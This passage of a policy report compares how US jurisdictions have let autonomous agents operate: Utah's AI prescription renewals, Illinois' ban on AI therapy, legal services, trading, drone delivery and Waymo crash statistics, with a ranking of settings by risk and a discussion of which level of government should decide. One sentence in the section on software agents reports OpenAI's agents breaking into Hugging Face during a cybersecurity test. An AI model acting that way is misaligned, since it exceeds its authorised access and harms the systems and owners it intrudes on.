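Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, said that patients' medical situations have often changed after six months, and gave blood thinners as one example. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, wanted Utah to demand data on refills before launch instead of collecting it afterward. The FDA required data before launch for IDx-DR, and nothing prevented Utah from doing the same. Doctronic could have run its AI on old renewal requests and compared its answers with doctors' decisions, without sending anything to a pharmacy.

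The American Medical Association has also objected, and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports a worry that people with addictions could manipulate automated systems. Excluding controlled drugs removes most of that danger.

Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI medical licenses, attributes the resistance mainly to doctors' fears for their income. Doctors do have an interest in keeping work that Doctronic wants to take over, but neither side's interest shows whether a chatbot can safely renew a blood thinner prescription.

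Supporters also cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. That would be 37,500 deaths, but his 30% includes people who can't afford the drugs, whom quicker renewals wouldn't help. The benefit could still be large, but Utah's trial hasn't yet measured it.

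The protests changed the program. Utah removed flecainide from Doctronic's list, along with butalbital, a sedative used for headaches. The state now bars companies in the sandbox from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. Doctronic had claimed in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and had capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The board also has a working group that reviews new proposals.

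Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft language for a permanent law that Utah's AI office published on November 24, 2026. The draft separates systems that wait for a clinician's decision from those that act first under an approved protocol and those that work "without meaningful review". Review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them, so checking renewals a day or a week later doesn't count. A company would also be accountable as a provider and couldn't escape malpractice claims.

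Other states could face the same dispute. The law firm Hooper Lundy says oversight of clinical AI remains unsettled in Arizona, Delaware and Texas, which also have sandboxes.

### Illinois bans AI therapy

In August 2025 Illinois took the opposite approach to mental health. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act lets licensed therapists use AI for paperwork and, with the client's written consent, for support such as transcribing sessions. AI may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make independent treatment decisions, and a licensed professional must review any treatment plan it drafts. A licensed professional must also conduct any therapy offered through AI. The state's licensing department can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

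In the same year, Utah passed a law that requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and limits what they may do with personal information. A company that meets these conditions can therefore offer a service in Utah that would be illegal in Illinois. Depression is no more dangerous in Illinois than in Utah, and both legislatures looked at much the same technology, so the rules differ because the legislatures disagreed about how much uncertainty to accept.

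The evidence in 2025 was compatible with either choice. Dartmouth researchers tested a chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults, and symptoms of depression fell by about half on average among users with that diagnosis. But the comparison group was on a waiting list and got no treatment, and researchers monitored the conversations so they could step in. The trial showed that a supervised chatbot can work better than no treatment, but it did not test whether an unsupervised one is safe for a suicidal teenager.

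Illinois has no process for companies to earn more freedom in stages, so a better trial would not open the state to them unless the legislature acted again. The ban also mainly covers services that offer therapy, though many people talk to general chatbots about their troubles. Some people who lose access to a specialized chatbot will presumably turn to a general one with fewer safeguards.

### Legal work

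State supreme courts usually control who may practice law. A company that wants an agent to give legal advice in Utah should therefore seek permission from the Utah Supreme Court, not the state's AI office. In 2020 the court opened its own sandbox, which let approved companies offer legal services through software or people who aren't lawyers, and sorted applicants by risk. Early entrants included Rocket Lawyer, which sells legal documents online. The court later tightened its entry rules, and the number of participants fell.

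Like Utah's reform, Arizona's, in force since 2021, changed who may profit from legal work, but it does much less for agents because it didn't change who or what may do that work. Arizona's supreme court dropped the rule that only lawyers may own law firms and share their fees, and it now licenses firms with outside owners. An AI company can own a law firm there and have its software do most of the drafting, but the firm still needs a responsible lawyer, and the ban on unlicensed practice remains.

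In 2023 the founder of DoNotPay, a company that advertised a "robot lawyer", planned to have an AI feed arguments through an earpiece to a defendant in traffic court. He dropped the idea after warnings that it could lead to prosecution. The stakes in a traffic case are about as low as they get in a courtroom, but the plan failed because no court had agreed to it. The Federal Trade Commission later made the company pay $193,000 and found that it had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer.

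Filling in forms was the first legal work that software was allowed to do, and in Texas that required legislation. Forms are usually less dangerous than court appearances, but a mistake in a will usually comes to light after the person who made it has died and can't correct it.

England has started more cautiously. In 2025 its solicitors' regulator authorized Garfield AI, a law firm whose software pursues unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. The software may not suggest case law, an area where language models tend to invent citations. Named solicitors are accountable for the work, and the client approves each step, so the software is not yet an autonomous agent. The regulator seems willing, and this seems to be one of the safer places to begin because the stakes are small and a person can catch errors.

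### Trading and financial advice

Finance opened to automation early because regulators licensed the firm and let it choose its tools. A broker must register, supervise its business and answer for its orders, whether a clerk or a program enters them. By the late 2000s, programs were placing a large share of American stock trades, and regulators did not have to approve each program. Automated investment advisers, which appeared around 2010, registered as ordinary advisers and had the same duty to act in the client's interest.

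Trading was a risky place to start. On August 1, 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Reviewing a sample of trades the next week could not have prevented the loss, so agents that act this quickly need limits built in beforehand. The Securities and Exchange Commission already required brokers to have automatic limits that block erroneous orders before they reach the market, and it fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls.

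Since 2017, FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, has also required brokerage employees who are mainly responsible for designing their firm's trading algorithms to pass an exam and register as securities traders. In June 2024 it reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool, and in its annual oversight report in December 2025 it warned about agents that act without human approval or beyond their intended authority.

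A brokerage that wants an agent to trade for customers needs no new permit, but it must be able to show how it supervises the agent. That is harder with a language model than with a fixed formula, because the firm can't list in advance everything the model might do. An outside developer that gives personal investment advice for pay will normally have to register as an adviser or work through a registered firm.

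### Delivery drones

Unlike driverless taxis, drones have one national regulator that decides where they may fly. Federal law gives the United States government exclusive sovereignty over the country's airspace, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) manages. In 2017 a federal court struck down parts of an ordinance in Newton, Massachusetts, that restricted low drone flights over private land. Cities can still use zoning to decide where drones take off and land.

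A company that wants to deliver other people's goods by drone for money over long distances needs an air carrier certificate, which the FAA designed for airlines and charter operators. Some of the rules assumed a crew, so drone companies needed exemptions from requirements such as keeping a flight manual on board. Wing, Alphabet's drone company, got the first certificate for drone delivery in April 2019 and began serving homes in Christiansburg, Virginia, that October. Its aircraft weighed about 11 pounds and carried small parcels over a town of some 22,000 people, so the FAA started with a fairly low-risk operation.

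The bigger obstacle was a rule that somebody must keep the drone in sight. Posting observers along each route costs money, as a monitor in every robotaxi would. The FAA lifted the requirement company by company. In July 2024 it allowed Wing and Zipline, another delivery company, to fly in the same airspace near Dallas without visual observers, using shared software to keep their drones apart. In August 2025 it proposed a general rule to replace these individual permissions.

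Because the FAA decides for the whole country, a town that doesn't want drone delivery has little say over the flights. In College Station, Texas, residents complained about noise from Amazon's drones. When Amazon asked the FAA in 2024 to let it raise its flights from 200 to 469 a day, the mayor wrote to the agency to object. Amazon still needed a local launch site, though, and it left after its lease on the site expired in 2025.

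Local governments may also know things the FAA doesn't. In October 2025, two Amazon drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Cranes go up and come down within months, and a city's building department is likely to hear about them before the FAA does.

National consent can also make a country the first to allow a service. Zipline began its first national delivery service in Rwanda in 2016, flying blood to hospitals. Rwanda's government wanted the drones and could approve them by itself, and slow roads made each delivery more valuable. The United States also had empty land to fly over and small clinics that could have used the service, but the FAA did not certify its first drone airline until two and a half years after the Rwandan service began.

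## Testing whether the order of opening matches the risk

Checking whether the safest settings opened first requires a single measure of risk for taxis, prescriptions and online shopping. Driverless taxis have by far the best data, but even for them the size of the safety gain depends on which human drivers are in the comparison.

### Measuring the risk of a setting

An analyst can measure risk in four steps:

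1. State the harm in terms that somebody could count, such as "a crash that injures someone" or "a renewal that a doctor would have refused".
2. Divide the number of harms by the amount of use, in miles, prescriptions or orders. A fleet that doubles in size will have about twice as many crashes even if it drives exactly as well as before.
3. Find the same rate for the person who would otherwise do the work. For a robotaxi, that is usually a taxi or ride-hailing driver, or the passenger driving home.
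4. Weigh the difference by how severe the harm is, whether anyone can undo it, and how much of it falls on people who did not choose the agent.

Step 4 takes judgment, but skipping it gives silly results. Suppose a shopping agent buys the wrong dishwasher part once in every 50 orders. Waymo's cars are in a crash that injures someone about once every 1.5 million miles. The shopping agent fails far more often, but the customer can return the part. A crash can break the leg of a pedestrian who never ordered the taxi, and that injury can't be undone.

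Risk can explain opening dates in three ways. Safer settings may open before dangerous ones, safer places may allow the same kind of agent earlier than dangerous ones, and one place may widen or narrow its permission as evidence comes in. These comparisons can give conflicting results. Differences between places are better evidence about law and politics, because the technology is much the same everywhere, whereas differences between settings partly reflect when each technology became good enough to use.

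### How often driverless taxis crash

The main independent study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund. It uses the crash reports that NHTSA has required from automated vehicle companies since 2021. These reports are hard to compare with police records because companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the account of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They reduced 1,692 records to 736 crashes and judged 159 of those at least possibly reportable. A Waymo car with no driver was involved in 64 of them.

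Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. People drove 222 billion non-freeway miles in the same urban areas. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% confidence interval, 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Its cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often, although that figure is based on only two crashes.

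The study depends on the researchers' judgment about which crashes people would report, but they counted every doubtful case against Waymo.

Waymo's own figures are newer and cover more driving. The company reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death (three, where human drivers would have had about 58).

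The count of three serious crashes may be too low. Teoh and colleagues found two driverless Waymo crashes with serious injuries by the end of 2024. *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes 2026), a Texas injury lawyer's reading of the federal files, lists two fatal crashes in 2025 and four more Waymo crashes labeled serious between June 2025 and July 2026, which brings the total to eight. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report records an incapacitating or fatal injury, and it excludes crashes whose police reports it could not get. Even if all eight belonged in the count, the reduction would still be about 86%.

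Waymo chose the outcomes and the human benchmark, which is a fair reason for suspicion. But it also publishes its mileage and crash list, so outsiders can recalculate its crash rates. The table compares Waymo's current rate of injury crashes per million miles with its own estimate of the human rate and with the rate that Teoh and colleagues calculated.

| City (year driverless service began) | Waymo | Human rate, by Waymo | Human rate, by IIHS | Reduction on each |
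|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix (2020) | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 71% or 58% |
| San Francisco (2022) | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 | 90% or 47% |
| Los Angeles (2023) | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 | 65% or 50% |
| Austin (2024) | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 | 84% or 63% |

Waymo adds an estimate of the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Dividing the IIHS rate by 0.68 makes the same correction and gives 1.96 for Phoenix and 2.54 for Los Angeles, almost exactly Waymo's numbers. It gives only 1.87 for San Francisco, so most of the gap there must have another cause, most likely geography. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most.

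Waymo's method is probably fairer for San Francisco. A reader who distrusts it can use the 47% figure, which is biased against Waymo because the company's count includes minor injuries that people would not have reported to the police.

Another objection is that the average driver sets too low a standard. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human bar "way too low", and Teoh and colleagues point out that the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A driver who crashed half as often as the average would have about 2.03 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate is more than a third lower than that. A driver who crashed a quarter as often as the average would crash less often than Waymo.

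The comparison depends less on which cars the human drivers have. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reviews a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those of all drivers and 90% lower than those of drivers of the newest cars.

Step 3 calls for a comparison with professional taxi and ride-hailing drivers, which is still missing. Waymo says no public data cover these drivers across a wide range of crashes. They may crash less than the average driver because they drive for a living, or more because they work long hours.

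### Empty cars and other companies

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of crash frequency because Waymo's competitors publish too little mileage data to compare crash rates. The study covers every company that files federal reports, and its comparison with human drivers uses 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024. A language model sorted the written accounts of the crashes into the categories that NHTSA uses for ordinary crashes.

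The share of crashes in which a car turned across another's path was 23% to 46% as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. In rear-end crashes serious enough to compare, the automated car hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times it was hit from behind, while the ratio for human drivers is one to one. The study can't show whether Zoox, for example, crashes more or less often than people do.

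Jang also measured the effect of empty cars. About half of the driverless cars in these crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes that met a threshold for severity, compared with 66% of similar crashes involving human drivers. Among driverless cars with passengers, the injury share was 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity.

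Putting fewer people at risk benefits the public, but it isn't evidence of better driving. Waymo answers that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment were 82% less frequent for its cars than for human drivers.

One weakness is that companies write the accounts that Jang's model read. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other party, but the model agreed in only seven, so Jang used the contact records for the rear-end result. Another reading of the reports reached a similar result, however. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

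People outside the car deserve separate attention because they did not choose to use the agent. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo hit cyclists slightly more often than human drivers did, but this was based on only three crashes, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about a third of the human rate to almost four times it. With five times the mileage, Waymo now reports 24 crashes that injured pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, where human drivers would have had about 201. Nine of those crashes injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected for human drivers.

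### What the mileage can show about deaths

Deaths are the most important harm and the hardest to measure. As with hidden faults in test miles, a fleet with a true rate of λ deaths per mile has an e^(−λN) chance of driving N miles without a death. That chance falls to 5% when λN is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate after N miles without a death is about 3/N.

Waymo had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by December 2025. If there had been no deaths, the 95% upper bound on its death rate would have been 3 divided by 170.7 million, or 1.8 per 100 million miles. Human driving in the United States causes about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so that record would not have shown that Waymo was safer. Showing that would have taken about 250 million miles without a death.

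Waymo has now passed 250 million miles, but its record is not perfect. Reyes lists three fatal crashes involving its cars through August 2026:

- In San Francisco in January 2025, several vehicles collided. Early reports did not blame the Waymo.
- In Tempe in September 2025, a motorcycle hit the rear corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn, and another car then struck the rider.
- In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into the opposite lane, where he struck an empty Waymo.

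Reyes stresses that none of these accounts settles who was at fault.

Two of the crashes happened before the end of June 2026, when the published mileage data end. With two events, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3, so the upper bound over 271.3 million miles is 2.3 per 100 million miles, compared with an observed rate of 0.74.

Waymo's figure of 0.74 counts any fatal crash in which a Waymo took part. The matching human figure is 2.2 per 100 million miles, based on the 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes that Teoh and colleagues recorded over 222 billion miles. The national death rate, which NHTSA (2026) estimates at 1.10 per 100 million miles in 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024, is not directly comparable because it counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash.

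| Human benchmark | Rate per 100 million miles | Expected in 271.3 million miles | Chance of two or fewer at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, all US roads, 2025 | 1.10 | 3.0 | 43% |
| Vehicles in fatal crashes, four urban areas, no freeways | 2.2 | 6.0 | 6% |

On the better-matched benchmark, Waymo's rate is about a third of the human rate, and a driver no safer than average would have done as well by chance about 6% of the time. That is encouraging but falls just short of the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

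The Dallas crash weakens the result a little. Waymo drove almost 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026, so it had probably driven about 305 million by the end of August. At the human rate, 6.7 fatal crashes would be expected over that distance, and the chance of three or fewer, the number Waymo has had, is about 10%. Waymo would need about 350 million miles with no further fatal crash to bring the upper bound on its fatal crash rate below the human rate. At the same pace, it would have reached that distance around the end of November. In mid-November, however, a Phoenix crash involving two Waymo cars left one person with life-threatening injuries, according to *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026).

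These comparisons do not cover freeways. Teoh and colleagues left them out because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them before 2025, and Waymo leaves them out of its human comparison because it has driven too few miles there. If Waymo had driven 10 million freeway miles with no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate would be 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the national average. Freeways are among the safest roads per mile for human drivers, so the benchmark there would be stricter. Analysts have also raised the limitation that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

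### Software agents have no mileage

For software agents, step 2 usually fails. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was serious, but outsiders don't know how many similar tests ran without trouble, so the rate could be one in a thousand or one in many millions. An incident in a cybersecurity test is also weak evidence of how often an agent that files expense claims causes harm.

The same problem has come up with self-driving cars. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) counted self-driving incidents in a public database and divided them by the miles companies had driven in California. Over the years, the count rose very slightly while the rate per mile drifted down. Neither trend was statistically distinguishable from no change, and the incidents were not limited to California, but the example shows that a count and a rate can move in opposite directions.

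Utah's prescription pilots come closer to a usable measure because each renewal can be counted as one use. But their early stages are too small to reveal rare, serious errors. They also lack a human benchmark, because doctors reviewed the AI's renewals but nobody reviewed a matching sample of renewals by doctors.

Regulators could fix part of this by asking companies to report how much their systems are used, along with any incidents. The California DMV proposed in February 2026 that companies report miles driven in deployment as well as in testing. Developers of software agents could report the number of tasks completed, by type. Coding agents and shopping agents would need separate totals, as freeway and city-street miles do.

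### Do safer places open first?

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. It is 1 when they match exactly, −1 when one is the reverse of the other and about 0 when they are unrelated. For n items, the formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks.

Waymo began driverless service in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, in that order. By the crash rates that Teoh and colleagues calculated for 2021 to 2024, the cities rank from safest to most dangerous as Phoenix, Los Angeles, San Francisco and Austin. Only San Francisco and Los Angeles swap places, so Σd² is 2 and Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) is 0.8. This looks like good evidence that Waymo opened in safer cities first.

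By Waymo's injury rates through June 2026, Austin is the safest city, followed by Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The Spearman rank correlation between opening order and safety is now −0.2 (Σd² = 12). Austin moved from last to first because its earlier figure rested on two crashes in about 555,000 miles. Four cities are too few to prove whether opening order matches risk, and officials could not have used either set of numbers because the data come from after each city opened.

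Closed places are harder still to judge because they have no driverless miles, so the best available evidence is a comparison of their conditions with those of open places. Waymo says it opened in Denver in September 2026. Denver gets much more snow than Washington, D.C., where the law still requires a driver. If winter weather explained Washington's delay, Denver should have waited longer. Waymo's published crash data don't yet include any city with appreciable snowfall, so a good record in snow was not the reason Denver opened.

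### What officials do after an incident

Waymo's overall crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, according to Teoh and colleagues, but officials have since intervened over specific faults. California's freeway restriction came after Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into construction zones. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether Waymo had fixed an earlier fault that made its cars pass stopped school buses.

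The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known school bus incidents happened after November 17, 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had installed the fix everywhere. Chen's (2026) *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* also describes the query as a test of whether the recall worked. The timing proves that the fix did not end the problem, but the fix may still have reduced it. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, compared with about 171 million in all the years before, and a fleet growing that fast will have many recent incidents even if its behavior improves. A better measure would be illegal passes per stopped bus, but nobody has published that figure.

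Waymo reported no collisions in the school bus recall, so the measured harm under steps 1 to 3 was zero. Step 4 still justifies concern, because the people at risk are children who did not choose to use the car and the harm could be fatal. The same reasoning applies to road workers. Officials who act on such faults are responding to a narrower and more severe risk than an average crash rate measures.

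Companies also restrict their own service. In May 2026 Waymo recalled about 3,800 cars after some drove onto flooded roads, and it paused service in Atlanta when one stopped in flood water, according to Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). An analyst who counted only official orders would therefore underestimate the link between incidents and restrictions.

### Ranking seven settings

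The table ranks seven settings by when they first opened anywhere in the United States and by risk in two ways. A rank of 1 means earliest or least dangerous. The risk ranks are judgments, and readers can replace them with their own and redo the calculation.

| Setting | First opened | Order of opening | Risk by worst harm | Risk compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock trading | By the late 2000s | 1 | 2 | 6 |
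| Retinal screening | 2018 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Drone delivery | 2019 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Taxis on city streets | 2020 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Browsing and shopping | 2024 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Highway freight | 2025 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Prescription renewals | 2026 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

The ranking by worst harm runs from least to most severe, based on how badly one bad act could injure someone and whether the injury could be undone. Shopping and trading agents lose money. A missed eye disease can leave a patient blind, though a later exam may catch it. A falling drone can injure someone, a wrong prescription renewal can kill the patient, and a taxi or truck can kill several people who had no say in the risk. Trucks come last because they are heavier and travel faster than taxis.

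The other ranking is based on how the agent compares with the person who would otherwise do the work, and it treats missing evidence as a reason for caution. Driverless taxis come first because their crash data are the best. Retinal screening passed a trial before it was allowed. Drones replace some car trips, but no comparable injury rates exist for them. Doctors agreed with most of Doctronic's prescription renewals. Truck companies have published much less than Waymo. Trading programs can lose money faster than any clerk, as Knight Capital's did, and no failure rate is available for shopping agents.

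For the ranking by worst harm, Σd² is 28 and ρ is 0.50. For the ranking against people, Σd² is 48 and ρ is 0.14. With seven items, chance is an unlikely explanation only if ρ is at least about 0.79, so neither result shows that risk set the order.

The choice of settings moves the answer even more than the choice of ranking.

| Settings included | ρ, by worst harm | ρ, compared with people |
|---|---|---|
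| All seven | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Without browsing and shopping | 0.83 | −0.09 |
| All seven plus advice in traffic court | 0.07 | 0.43 |

Shopping agents opened late only because the technology was not ready before 2024, so there is good reason to drop them from the list. Without them, the order of opening follows worst harm closely. There is also good reason to add traffic court, because a list of only open settings leaves out cases where authority may have blocked a safe use. No court has let an AI advise a defendant through an earpiece, although traffic court ranks among the safest settings by worst harm, since losing a case does little lasting damage. When traffic court is added, the correlation almost disappears.

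The ranking against people can also make settings that opened early look safer in hindsight. Taxis rank as the safest because they have been on the road long enough to produce evidence. Ranking each setting by what officials knew when it opened would be fairer, but nobody recorded a failure rate beforehand for most of the seven settings. Retinal screening is the main exception.

### Other explanations for the order

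Officials may respond to visible harm. Teoh and colleagues observe that two notorious crashes, Uber's in 2018 and Cruise's in 2023, were enough to end those companies' programs. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, a group of state safety officials, warned in July 2026 against overreacting to "a single viral video", according to Smart Cities Dive.

But visible harm alone does not explain how regulators respond, because deaths do not always bring the harshest response. California banned Waymo from some roads after its cars drove into construction zones, but not after the fatal San Francisco crash of January 2025. Who was at fault seems to matter more than how bad the outcome looked. Visible harm probably matters most when there is little other evidence about safety. Cruise published little mileage, so in 2023 a shocking crash was a large part of what the public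 knew about its safety.

Opposition from organized workers explains the opening dates fairly well. Drivers' unions have fought robotaxis and driverless trucks, and doctors' groups have fought AI prescribing. Those three settings opened fourth, sixth and seventh of the seven. If the order were random, a given three settings would come that late or later in 2 of the 35 possible combinations, or about 6% of the time. But the same three also have the most severe worst-case harms, so the test can't separate worker opposition from risk. It also depends on deciding which settings faced organized opposition, and anyone deciding that would already know the dates.

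Comparing places can better separate the effects of risk and politics. New York's robotaxi plan failed after taxi drivers and transport unions campaigned against it, while Waymo was carrying passengers in Phoenix and Los Angeles with much the same cars. These cities probably differ much less in risk than in politics. The comparison is still not a clean test, because New York also had a rule requiring drivers to keep a hand on the wheel, which predates driverless cars and had nothing to do with the unions.

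Rules written for human workers affected drone delivery, highway freight and prescription renewals, which opened third, sixth and seventh. That pattern would arise by chance about 11% of the time. Retinal screening shows how much the form of a rule matters. IDx-DR, as a medical device, had to prove that it worked, whereas Doctronic's service needed the state to waive its licensing rules before it could issue even the lowest-risk renewal.

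Companies' own choices are the easiest explanation to check, because the final approval and the first ride usually have separate dates. A short gap between them suggests that the company was waiting for permission, and a long one that it was waiting for its own technology or for customers. Zoox planned to start charging for rides in Las Vegas 11 days after receiving its federal exemption, and Waymo carried its first public riders in San Diego 18 days after the utilities commission's approval. In both cases, the start date depended on approval. On California's freeways, the timing was Waymo's choice, since it had permission at least eight months before it opened rides to the public.

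The gap has to be measured from the last consent, not the first. Measuring from the DMV's approval for San Diego would wrongly suggest that Waymo took nine months to get ready. The method also misses companies that never apply. A robotaxi firm that expects a refusal in Boston may launch in Tampa instead, and Boston's records will contain neither an application nor a refusal.

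## Choosing which level of government decides

A legislature that wants agents allowed in the safest settings first can change which level of government has the power to refuse them. Economic theory suggests, as a starting point, that rules should be made by the most local government that can manage the issue and that bears the full effects of its own policy (Fu and Phillips-Robins, *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, 2025). This principle is hard to apply to robotaxis because some of their effects are local and others are widespread. A car that blocks a bus lane delays people on one street, but a fault in its software is probably in every car the company runs.

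### What cities know and pay for

In *Urban Robotics* (2018), Woo, Whittington and Arkin, a lawyer, an economist and a roboticist, make a detailed case for city control based on how engineers develop robots. A delivery robot or driverless car works among curbs, lanes and signals that a city designs and maintains, so making it work well means repeatedly adjusting and testing both the machine and the street. A higher government that takes over street rules from the city interrupts that process, and the city still has to deal with the results. Its residents risk collisions, and its budget may lose parking charges and traffic fines, which driverless cars can largely avoid.

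San Francisco's blackout fits this argument, since local emergency crews had to deal with the problem before the state did. But local control doesn't guarantee caution. Some cities have courted robot companies, and the mayor of Miami-Dade County, Florida, wanted the world to know that Miami was ready to be a testbed. A city council also answers only to its own voters. If Minneapolis kept robotaxis out, suburban residents who can't drive would lose rides into the city without a say in the decision.

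Few cities could afford engineers able to judge a driving system. Cities have a better claim to decide where a robot may stop, which streets close for a parade and what companies should pay for road space.

### States as laboratories

Supporters of state power often call the states laboratories of democracy. The Heritage Foundation's *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy* makes the conservative case that states should test ideas and learn from failure. Kohler (2025), in *Technology Federalism*, describes states as the first to regulate technologies on which Congress has been slow to act. Rubenstein, in *Federalism & Algorithms* (2025), adds that states can run experiments in parallel, so lawmakers find out sooner what works and can regulate in small steps.

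States learn little from parallel experiments if they all run the same one, and state lawmakers do borrow from each other. *Future of AI Is in the States*, which uses autonomous vehicle laws as a case study, argues that policies already spread from state to state and will keep doing so. Kohler describes a working group of more than 100 legislators from over two dozen states, convened by Connecticut senator James Maroney. Maroney's bill on algorithmic discrimination became the template for Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but it failed in Connecticut after the governor threatened a veto. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, and Texas narrowed its own before passing it, according to Fu and Phillips-Robins. Similar bills had four different outcomes, more variety than a common template would suggest.

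Colorado could have tested the idea, but it replaced its law before the law took effect, so nobody learned whether the duties reduced discrimination. American cities ran a more informative experiment when many of them deregulated taxis between the 1960s and the 1980s. According to defenders of regulation, fares rose and service got worse. Most of the large cities eventually brought regulation back. Smith and Wansley cite this history in *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), but they also think the old rules gave taxi companies little reason to innovate.

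Whether a state's mistakes hurt only its own residents depends on the agent. Smith and Wansley observe that every robotaxi in a company's fleet runs a copy of the same driving system. A fault that Arizona regulators miss is probably on the road in Texas too. Utah's prescription pilots, by contrast, directly put only patients in Utah at risk, and other states can wait for the results. The argument for using states as laboratories is therefore stronger for licensed work than for driving.

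A state can also use evidence from elsewhere. California asks a company that wants a deployment permit to report its test miles and crashes in other places, so careful testing in Arizona can help the company's application. A ban produces no such evidence, so Illinois will not learn from its own ban how well a supervised AI therapist would have worked there.

Rubenstein concedes that state power has costs. Residents of states with fewer technical staff may get weaker protection, and rules that differ between states burden startups more than large companies. Kennedy, Okolo and Grillaert worry in *Risks of State-Led AI Governance in a Federal Policy Vacuum* (2025) that states will be less able to resist pressure from the AI industry, and use California as their example. But moving a decision to another level of government mostly moves the lobbying with it. Companies also lobby Congress, and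 Rubenstein blames their success there for much of the patchwork of state laws they complain about. Uber and Lyft got around hostile cities by persuading state legislatures to override them.

### The case for national rules

Complying with a set of rules costs a company roughly the same whether it serves a thousand customers or a million. If complying with each state's rules cost $1 million a year, complying in all fifty states would cost $50 million, which Alphabet could easily pay and a startup could not. Fu and Phillips-Robins think central rules suit markets with large economies of scale, such as the development of general-purpose AI models. But they see self-driving cars as an area where states have traditional advantages and local experiments can help everyone.

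Interstate trade is another reason for national rules. A Cato Institute essay collects Supreme Court cases in which state rules obstructed national commerce. Arizona penalized railroads for running trains of more than 14 passenger cars or 70 freight cars. The state defended the limits as a safety measure, and Congress had not overridden them. In *Southern Pacific v. Arizona* (1945), the Court held that if train length needed uniform regulation, one national authority had to provide it. The Court later rejected Iowa's limit on truck length and a Wisconsin rule so burdensome that trucks detoured around the state.

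A state law requiring a person in every heavy truck could have a similar effect. A driverless truck going from Dallas to Atlanta would have to pick someone up at the state line or take another route. But a trucking company that challenged the law couldn't count on winning. The essay draws a three-part test from these cases, but no court has adopted it as a doctrine, and Rubenstein notes that the Supreme Court has been narrowing this limit on state power.

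Some supporters of national rules worry that one large state will set the rules for the others. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, says California's SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, would in effect have set national policy because most major AI companies are headquartered in the state. Fu and Phillips-Robins think Congress should step in against a single state's rule only if the rule is an outlier, is substantively flawed and could realistically become the national standard.

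California's order keeping Waymo off freeways meets the last part of that test, since Waymo also left freeways in three other states. But a large state's influence is a problem mainly when its rule is bad, and this order is hard to call flawed because Waymo's cars had driven into work zones.

A single national regulator can also be a bottleneck. Critics say the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration have slowed innovation more than safety justifies. Companies that expect national rules to be lighter may be disappointed, because an agency that replaces fifty state regulators can also block a company in every state.

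### How Congress handled earlier technologies

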